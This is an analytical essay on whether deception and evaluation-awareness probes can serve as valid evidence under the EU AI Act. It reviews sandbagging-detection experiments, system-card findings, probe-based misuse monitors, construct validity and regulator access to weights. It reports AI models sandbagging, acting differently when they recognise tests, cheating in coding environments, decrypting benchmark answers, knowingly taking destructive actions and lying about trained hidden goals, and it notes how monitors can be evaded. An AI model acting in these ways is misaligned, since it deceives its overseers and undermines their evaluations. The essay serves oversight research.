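The false positives came mostly from behavioural evidence. The blue team used AI agents to read transcripts, and the agents found suspicious patterns in harmless models. One was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team thought its mistakes looked deliberate. Changing the prompt was no better as a test. The team expected a helpful instruction to improve a sandbagging model more than a harmless one, but some harmless models improved just as much, in some cases after a prompt irrelevant to the task.

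The probes would have led the team to better predictions. It had trained them with much the same recipe as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and they gave the broad sandbagger clearly higher scores than the reference model across many tests. No other model's scores were so consistently high. The team noticed this and didn't act on it, because it had several reasons to distrust the probes:

- Harmless quirks of style, such as overusing double negatives, set them off.
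- One harmless model looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied sample, the effect disappeared.
- They failed on the second sandbagger, which held back only on a set of hacking exercises.

The team at least knew about the last of these failures, because it had told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose. The score did not rise for the second sandbagger, so the team ignored that probe. A provider could include the same check in a Model Report with little extra work.

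In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem, then reran the test. The broad sandbagger improved so much that the team went from 25 to 96 percent confident it was sandbagging. The team also correctly identified one of the harmless models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the second sandbagger and finished with two of five verdicts right. It ran out of time to try the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that a single demonstration would have raised the second sandbagger's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

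The best detector was therefore a behavioural test that required access to the weights. It also produced false alarms. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions after training, which looks just like mild sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a capability, but not to rely on it to decide whether a model was sandbagging. This fits Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which already suggests fine-tuning.

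Unlike a probe, this kind of fine-tuning requires a correct solution for the model to copy, and there may not be one for a task that no expert has solved. This seems to be the best argument for developing sandbagging probes further, although Taylor and colleagues tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging after the game and found them about as useful as the deception probes.

One blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, are too few to estimate error rates. The rules also made detection easier by barring the red team from training its models to evade the probes. In other ways, the rules made detection harder than it might be in practice. If a model sandbagged without being trained to, its reasoning might reveal this, whereas these models had learned to sandbag without reasoning.

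### Internal measurements in release documents

A system card is the report an AI company publishes on a model's tests when it releases the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, devoted 26 of its roughly 150 pages to evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's later cards also include such evidence and concentrate on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

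The latest figures on evaluation awareness are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. In Anthropic's automated audits, an AI agent puts the model through many scenarios. An investigator with interpretability tools then examines each transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

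The 43 percent figure depends on two layers of interpretation, the investigator's and the judge's, so it isn't a probe reading of the activations, and a change in either interpretation could change the number. Comparing the figure across models is safer than taking it at face value, as long as Anthropic kept the method the same.

If the figure is roughly right, then in more than two-fifths of the scenarios the model did something partly because it took the situation for a test, which seriously qualifies the rest of the audit. But cheema's main complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The audit might make the model look better than it is, because the model is more careful when it suspects a test, or worse, because it plays along with an artificial scenario that it would refuse in real life.

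Anthropic has tested earlier models by suppressing the directions in their activations that represent being tested. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from the company deploying the model, but had little effect on other measures. Similar suppression increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 more than it had in the models before it. Anthropic called this moderately concerning in the April 2026 card and released the model.

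The Opus 4.6 result most obviously suggests that the model behaves slightly worse when it doesn't register that it may be under test. Anthropic suggested instead that checking for a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, both in real use and in audits. Suppressing that check would then disable a safeguard, and the increase in misuse would not be evidence about ordinary deployment. Mowshowitz thinks testing which explanation is right should not be very hard. Researchers could, for instance, check whether the same directions are active when real users make harmful requests.

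The suppression of test awareness may also have been incomplete. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often that it was being tested, but the effect on its unspoken awareness was less clear. If a provider suppressed only the mentions of testing and saw no change in behaviour, it might wrongly conclude that awareness made no difference.

These measurements seem to have had little influence on companies' conclusions about risk, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment affecting everything they do: the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, its analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Internal measurements are one part of that assessment, alongside the behavioural audits. The report also acknowledges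 that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings fit the same pattern. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 to say that the alignment risk was "very low". By the time of the Mythos 5.1 card, it had raised the rating to "low" because of the models' behaviour, citing the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluation awareness was 8 percentage points higher in Mythos 5.2 than in the previous Mythos model, and the rating stayed at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but objects that such assessments consist of gathering a lot of data and then judging by feel.

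The internal results may never have been bad enough to matter, but a regulator reading these cards would want to know what result would have been bad enough.

Outside evaluators have sometimes assessed models without examining their internals. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, used API access and information that Anthropic supplied to assess Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model's release.

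### Probes as misuse monitors

Companies that need to check every conversation for dangerous requests have a more practical reason to use probes, which require far less computation than the usual alternative, a text classifier. Such a classifier is often a second language model that takes the conversation as input and outputs whether to block it. The main model has already computed its activations, so applying a probe to a list of 4,000 of them takes about 8,000 extra arithmetic operations per token. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or two million times as many.

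Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattack requests and found that pairing a probe with a language model gave the best accuracy for the compute used. The probe checks everything, and the language model, which takes more compute to run, checks only what the probe flags. Google has since used such probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why this works. Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 100 ask for help with an attack. A language model that catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless prompts would catch 95 attacks and block about 5,000 innocent users. If a probe that also catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts screens them first, it passes about 10,100 prompts to the language model. The language model then catches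 90 attacks, five fewer than before, and blocks about 50 innocent users, 99 percent fewer than before, at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

The calculation assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes. An attacker who finds phrasing that gets past both would succeed much more often than calculated. Harmless prompts that one wrongly flags are also likely to be flagged by the other, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

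Use in production shows that probes can be fast and reliable enough for a commercial service. It is weaker support for a deception score, because misuse is easier to label than deception. Engineers can usually tell from a prompt's text whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, so they can collect thousands of labelled examples and check the probe's mistakes by reading them. They can't label a model's unspoken intentions in the same way.

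### What only internal access could show

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability research often lacks a proper comparison with simpler methods. Where researchers have made the comparison, behavioural methods have usually found the same thing or done better. Testers who used strong enough methods could detect both the planted objectives and the deliberate underperformance from what the models wrote or how they scored.

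A model's behaviour can reveal evaluation awareness without a probe. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on finding obscure information on the web, it in some cases worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic also reported in Claude Sonnet 5's card that the model mentioned much more often than earlier models did that it was being tested.

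A simple experiment can show whether the awareness affects behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in a setting that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it gives a direction and a size for the effect, which cheema found missing from the card.

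The findings most likely to have needed internal access concern things the model didn't say. One example is from Anthropic's study of Fable 5 during training, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the model's card. In coding environments that were especially open to cheating, about 24 percent of episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, which the model almost never mentioned. This awareness seemed to affect how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code itself. Someone reading the transcripts would have seen slightly overcautious prose and had no particular reason to connect it with grading.

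Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these were transgressions. Anyone with the logs could see the actions, but not whether the model recognised them as wrong. That affects the remedy, because a model that doesn't know a rule needs different training from one that knows the rule and breaks it.

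Both findings are hard to check. If the model gives no outward sign of what the readout indicates, there is nothing independent to compare the readout with. Suppression experiments are easier to check. They require access to the activations, and changing the prompt can't quite replace them, because rewriting a test to look more realistic also changes the task. But their results are ordinary transcripts, with and without the suppression, which an official who knows nothing about activations could read side by side.

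## Does a trait score measure the trait it is named after?

A probe that separates two sets of transcripts has detected some difference between them, but its accuracy alone can't show that the difference is deceptiveness. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s and developed many of the checks that researchers now apply to probes.

### How psychologists validate a trait

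An employer who hires by test score can later check whether the high scorers were good at the job. A psychologist who measures anxiety has nothing as definite to check the score against, because no single observation settles how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after, and the psychologist has to argue for this from many pieces of evidence.

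In their invented example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. But the score also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

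*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure. Measures of one trait should agree across different methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should diverge even when they use the same method (discriminant validity). The second check is needed because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. In a 1934 study that the paper re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected the children's general impressions of each other.

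A deceptiveness probe can go through the same checks. Suppose a provider scores 500 transcripts with its probe, and people who know the facts grade the same transcripts for deception. A correlation of 0.45 between the scores and the grades would be some evidence that the probe measures deception. That evidence is weaker if the probe's scores correlate 0.70 with those of a role-play probe built the same way, because the scores then agree more closely with a measure of a different trait than with another measure of deception.

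Some internal measurements have shown good convergence. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks inside models for the pattern of correlations between psychological scales found in people. A control with synthetic data showed that the probe exaggerated this pattern, but after a correction, the strength of the internal pattern still correlated at 0.88 with the models' behaviour.

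When methods disagree, the probe can also be the more accurate one. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. None of the eight models could tell real alterations from sham ones, but a linear probe distinguished them at well above chance in the two models tested. The researchers could tell which method was more accurate because they had made the alterations themselves, but researchers studying deception can rarely check their methods this way.

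### Nobody can be sure which transcripts are deceptive

To measure a probe's error rate, researchers need transcripts in which they know whether the model was deceiving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

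Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. In other cases, the model seems to be writing fiction. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent and has the president ask about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, so it had probably taken the prompt for a writing exercise.

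A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim "I am Qwen" may not have been a lie.

Lies are hard to label correctly in large datasets. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples, largely by comparing what models said when asked neutrally with what they said under pressure. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed the cases with full information. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. For most of these families, they found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

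Wrong labels can make a good probe look bad, too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it, and got an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that the model didn't believe it had this goal in the context of the test. When they put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and they checked it with a second interpretability method, but researchers could excuse almost any failure by arguing that the labels were wrong.

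One way around the problem is to measure a narrower trait. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, using cases where the model contradicts a fact stated earlier in the conversation. Anyone can check these labels by reading the conversation, and they estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong. But a model can also deceive by omission or with misleading true statements, and the Code's definition of deception covers both.

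Cooney and colleagues instead trained models whose beliefs they could verify. One model believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form and explained in its written reasoning that it did so because the user was a woman. The researchers acknowledge that their method is somewhat circular, because it can only produce lies that researchers already know how to expose in at least one setting.

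Cronbach and Meehl give a more hopeful precedent, the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, even though touch is a poor standard. Thermometers proved more consistent than touch, physicists later explained why mercury expands, and people stopped checking the readings by hand. A probe could likewise become more reliable than its imperfect labels if its scores turned out to follow regular patterns that the labels missed. Deception probes don't have that kind of record yet.

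### What else a probe may detect

Let T be 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one, and let N be 1 if the reply is role-play and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a probe's score is:

s = T + 0.5N

Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a probe's accuracy can't identify what its score measures. In one example, deceptive replies score 1 or 1.5, and honest ones score 0 or 0.5. The probe ranks every deceptive reply above every honest one, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet turning an honest reply into role-play moves the score halfway towards deception.

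Klein then measured the effect by training probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data where opinions of the food and service matched 90 percent of the time. Among probes with equivalent accuracy on one model, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the score gap between good and bad service. When food and service were unrelated in the training data, the average shift fell to between 2 and 28 percent among the most accurate probes. A provider can therefore greatly reduce the effect of a confound if it has thought of it.

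The classic check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers replace the real labels with random ones and train the same kind of probe again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

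If a probe gets 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on random ones, its selectivity is the difference, 5 points, and it may have memorised its examples. A score of 55 percent on the random labels would give a much more reassuring 40 points. The design of the random-label task also matters. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one fixed random label, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is unlike real language because the best way to solve it is pure memorisation.

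For a trait score, the larger limitation is that a control task with random labels doesn't catch confounds. A probe that detects role-play but is labelled a deception probe would still have high selectivity, because the activations do contain information about role-play. Researchers can adapt the control to a confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that might only have detected how far along a chain of reasoning each activation came from. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC. A provider could likewise shuffle deception labels separately within role-play and within ordinary conversation.

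Published deception probes have done badly on tests of this kind. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther, a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. The widely used method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which contrasts instructions to be honest and dishonest, fell from an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.44 on Llama 3.3 70B.

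In another of their tests, the prompt asked for a sum, with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance at ranking the correct answer as the honest one, so they seem to have learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. The exception did well here but was completely wrong on a different test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions do not consistently rank actual lies above honest statements. The training labels for these probes record whether the model was instructed to deceive, but a model can also lie without being told to.

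To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt demands wrong answers. Their probe scored 0.98 on the character test and a perfect 1 on three tests for confounds. The character test result is better evidence than the perfect scores, because they had designed the training data to remove those three confounds. There are probably more confounds to find. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.17 on the character test.

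### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Even with good labels and no obvious confound, a probe may detect only the kind of deception it was trained on. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies that researchers trained into them. According to Cooney and colleagues, detectors' balanced accuracy was near chance in many of its settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognized as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

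Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found the same gap with lies for which they had verified the underlying beliefs. The table gives median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

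A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. They also found an error in the threshold code behind the well-known result by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

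Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research non-profit FAR.AI, have the best reply so far. They trained larger probes, some of which combine many layers and tokens, on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Cooney and colleagues' probes had scored about 0.75 on trained lies. On a separate test of sabotage by agents, performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

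So the poor results of earlier probes were partly due to narrow training data. It is less clear whether variety alone is enough. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models as lie detectors instead of using probes. Their AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and combining datasets didn't help. Their experiment was much smaller, with about 5,000 examples per training set, which may explain the difference. Their results also show that lie detectors that don't measure activations can generalise poorly too.

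### When a simple question does as well

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with a much simpler method, which was to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. Its median AUROC over the eight models with hidden goals was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most elaborate probe.

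The agreement between two rather different methods is some evidence of validity, but it also means that the probe added little on that task. Probes were more useful for catching sabotage by agents. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a strong language model reading the transcript, with false alarms held at 1 percent. A provider therefore needs to make this comparison separately for each use.

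Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could identify lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply prompted to. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models' behaviour better than interpretability methods did. If a single question can match a complicated trait score, anyone using the score has to justify the extra assumptions behind it, though these results don't make the score invalid.

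### What steering leaves open

Steering can show that a direction influences what a model does, but it is weaker evidence that the direction is named correctly. Suppose a direction represents obedience to the system prompt, and researchers test it with system prompts that tell the model to lie. Steering along the direction will produce more lies, and the researchers may conclude that it represents deception. They could separate the two explanations by steering again with a system prompt that asks for honesty. The model should now lie less if the direction represents obedience, and more if it represents deception.

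A failed steering test is also hard to interpret, since the direction can still be a good detector. A provider needs a causal result to claim that the model lies *because of* what the probe detects, but not to claim only that high scores correlate with deceptive replies.

Claims about mechanism face a further difficulty, which is that several explanations can fit the same evidence. Statisticians would call this non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search of small trained networks for circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

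These were small networks doing simple tasks, and large models could be better or worse in this respect. Having several incompatible explanations may hardly matter for a classifier. If three explanations all predict that a high score means a false statement, a regulator can use the score without choosing between them. But the choice matters when explanations that agree on every test make different predictions about an untested situation.

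### Do models have stable traits?

All of this assumes that a model has a trait to measure. A model may instead have only tendencies that one prompt brings out and another suppresses.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that whether larger models scored higher on evaluation awareness depended on the prompts used to build the probe. These probes are built from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and tried all 36 pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5, keeping the tasks the same. Measured awareness rose with model size under one pair (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Adding prompt wordings would have made comparisons between models much more reliable, while adding test questions would barely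 have helped.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) restates the rule from psychology that a measurement cannot be highly valid unless it is reliable. Noël's scores fail the reliability requirement. But four small, closely related models may not differ much in awareness, in which case any measurement would attribute little of the variance to the model. His result is a strong objection to comparing models with a single prompt, but as he says, it doesn't show that models lack the trait. Deception probes have the same problem. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them and found that system prompt design explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance.

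Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example in which the trait itself seems to depend on context. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. When the prompt identified a business customer, the probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent. When the prompt identified a free user, it flagged 2 percent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona didn't believe it had a hidden goal, in which case the probe was right both times.

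Some evidence also points to stability. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues could still identify which answers the ordinary assistant would consider true while the model was playing a flat-earther. Something about the assistant's beliefs evidently survives a change of role, at least when a short prompt creates the role rather than training.

The two views are closer than they look. Cronbach and Meehl write that a person with a trait "will, in situation X, act in manner Y (with a stated probability)". Human traits also depend on circumstances, and a shy person may not be shy with everyone. A provider must therefore sample enough situations for its score to describe the model. On present evidence, one score per model is too few. A table of scores by type of user, task and persona would be easier to defend, and it would fit the Code's idea of a propensity as a tendency.

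### Why a clean result is weaker than an alarm

Bird Labs also shows what can go wrong when a probe finds nothing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and treats the figures above as error rates for a whole assessment.

| Tested as | Chance of a hidden goal after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | 84% | 0.7% |
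| Free user | 10% | 10% |
| Unknown, either equally likely | 73% | 5.6% |

The bottom row is closest to a real assessment, because a provider doesn't know which persona might be hiding something. An alarm still raises the probability sevenfold, while a clean result lowers it by slightly less than half. An alarm also gives investigators a transcript to examine and follow up with other methods. After a clean result, they can rely only on the probe's record on other models.

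To show that a mechanism is absent, a provider would have to search everywhere it could be. A probe tests for one named property, at chosen layers and tokens, in the situations someone thought to include. Sparse autoencoders search more widely, but they reconstruct activations imperfectly, and their results also depend on the prompts. No current method measures how much of a model's computation it has covered.

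Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other audit tools. The strong hope is that they will support statements such as "model M does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. Later, larger probes come closer to the strong hope when researchers can name the goal and it is active in the context, but they do little for goals nobody has thought of.

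Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability is needed to fully establish alignment, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for, and that testing from outside may never rule out a hidden backdoor. They are probably right that behavioural tests can't prove a backdoor is absent either. That is a reason to develop internal methods further, but it doesn't make a clean result from today's internal methods stronger evidence.

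### Behavioural tests have the same problem

A benchmark score also needs construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to tests of abstract abilities such as "reasoning". They ask, for example, whether a test's tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and whether its results correlate with those of tests of similar abilities and only those tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the same criterion for mathematics benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores for other abilities.

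Tests of honesty are harder to defend than tests of mathematics. MASK would count Gemini as dishonest for playing a secret agent, though an actor who says the same lines isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real products. Results from such a test may show how models behave in obvious tests.

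Evaluation awareness similarly makes other behavioural evidence less reliable. For example, adding one line about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less. Internal measurements could in principle correct for this, but not if they come from a single pair of prompts. Noël found that even a direction containing no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published awareness scores, because the test prompts and the real ones differed so much in form.

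One advantage of behavioural tests is that the transcript can show the harmful act itself. If a model deletes a user's files in a test, the tester doesn't have to identify the trait behind the deletion, and only has to argue that the model might do the same in use.

### Marks against the Code

The Code judges both kinds of evidence by internal validity (whether a result is sound within the test) and external validity (whether it reflects behaviour outside the test). The ratings below are for deception, the hardest case for both kinds of evidence.

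| Criterion | Trait score from a probe | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: sample size and statistics | Good. Scoring thousands of transcripts costs little. | Good for short tasks, harder for long ones. |
| Internal: confounds | Poor for most published probes, better with balanced training data. | Poor where role-play or obvious test prompts could explain the result. |
| Internal: separate training and test data | Good, if the test includes new kinds of deception. | Fair. A model may have seen the questions in training. |
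| Internal: same result under changed conditions | Poor with one prompt wording, untested with many. | Fair to poor. One added line can change the result. |
| External: guide to conduct in use | Fair for kinds of deception like those in training, poor for hidden goals in general. | Fair, but worse the more often the model recognises tests. |

A careful provider could give a probe respectable internal validity with existing methods: balanced training data, edits that change only the suspected confound, controls that shuffle labels within groups, and several prompt wordings. None of these is expensive, and a Model Report that omitted them would deserve little weight.

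External validity is harder to improve because it depends on knowing how models deceive when nobody has asked or trained them to, and researchers have few confirmed cases of this. Validity would be better for a score that measures something people can check by reading, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Sycophancy falls in between, since a reader can see that a model has dropped a correct answer but can't always tell why.

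## Can the AI Office or an outside evaluator check such a measurement?

The AI Office has the legal power to examine a model's weights to check a trait score, but there is no public sign that it has done so. Most outside evaluators have had far less access, though OpenAI began offering some of them more in late 2026. Even a valid score is of limited use to a regulator if only the provider can calculate it.

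### What a checker needs

A checker needs more to repeat a probe result than to rerun a benchmark, and how much more depends on what the checker wants to find out. Each row of this table lists what the checker needs in addition to everything in the rows above it.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the scores | Saved activations, the probe, the pooling rule, the threshold | Arithmetic errors |
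| Reproduce the activations | The transcripts and the exact model version | Activations that came from a different version |
| Test the probe on new text | A way to run the model on any text and read its activations | Poor performance outside the provider's examples |
| Rebuild the probe | The training examples, their labels, the choice of layer and the training settings | Wrong labels, confounds, results that depend on luck |
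| Review the choices | A record of every variant the provider tried and dropped | A favourable result picked from many |

The exact version matters because a model's public name can cover several sets of weights. Further training changes the activations, and so does storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. A provider can identify a version with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so a provider could print it in its Model Report.

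The AI Office or an outside evaluator also needs the measured version to remain available after the company has replaced it, because independent replication depends on continued access to the same model (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

The checker can feed the saved transcripts to the model and record the activations as it processes them, so the model doesn't have to write the same replies again. Rounding differences between chips might move a score from 4.33 to 4.32, so the checker and the provider should agree on a tolerance beforehand.

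Sending saved activations is practical. At 4,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations from one layer for 500 replies of 1,000 tokens each take up 4 gigabytes. But a checker who has only the activations can't tell which model produced them or whether someone edited the file. To verify either, the checker must be able to run the model or trust someone who can.

### What the Commission can demand

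Under Article 92 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check its provider's compliance with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

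Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but a provider could have disputed whether that includes weights. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, largely settles the question. Under its Article 2, the European Commission can request access to the weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

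Activations are surely part of the state of a running model, although the regulation doesn't name them, and anyone who can run the weights can compute them. The right to modify that state should also cover steering. An evaluator could rerun a deception probe, suppress the direction it uses, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A provider could reasonably object if the Commission demanded weights just to rerun a benchmark, but objecting would be much harder if the provider's own case for safety rested on a probe. Relying on internal evidence therefore strengthens the AI Office's case for inspecting the model's internals, and some providers may avoid using such evidence for that reason.

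Each access decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, which is useful because a slow connection could make processing thousands of transcripts impractical. Providers must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

However, the duty to give access may not extend to the probe, because it covers the elements of the model and a probe is arguably separate software. The probe's training examples and the list of discarded variants are even less likely to count as part of the model. The AI Office could instead request all of these under Article 91, but it can't obtain records the provider never kept.

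The Commission can also require a provider to disable logging that would track the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute welcomed this rule in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. But logs are the usual way to establish afterwards what somebody ran. With the provider's logging off, the Commission would have to keep its own complete record, or its result would be as hard to repeat as the provider's.

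### Who would carry out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the Scientific Panel. To assess their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert.

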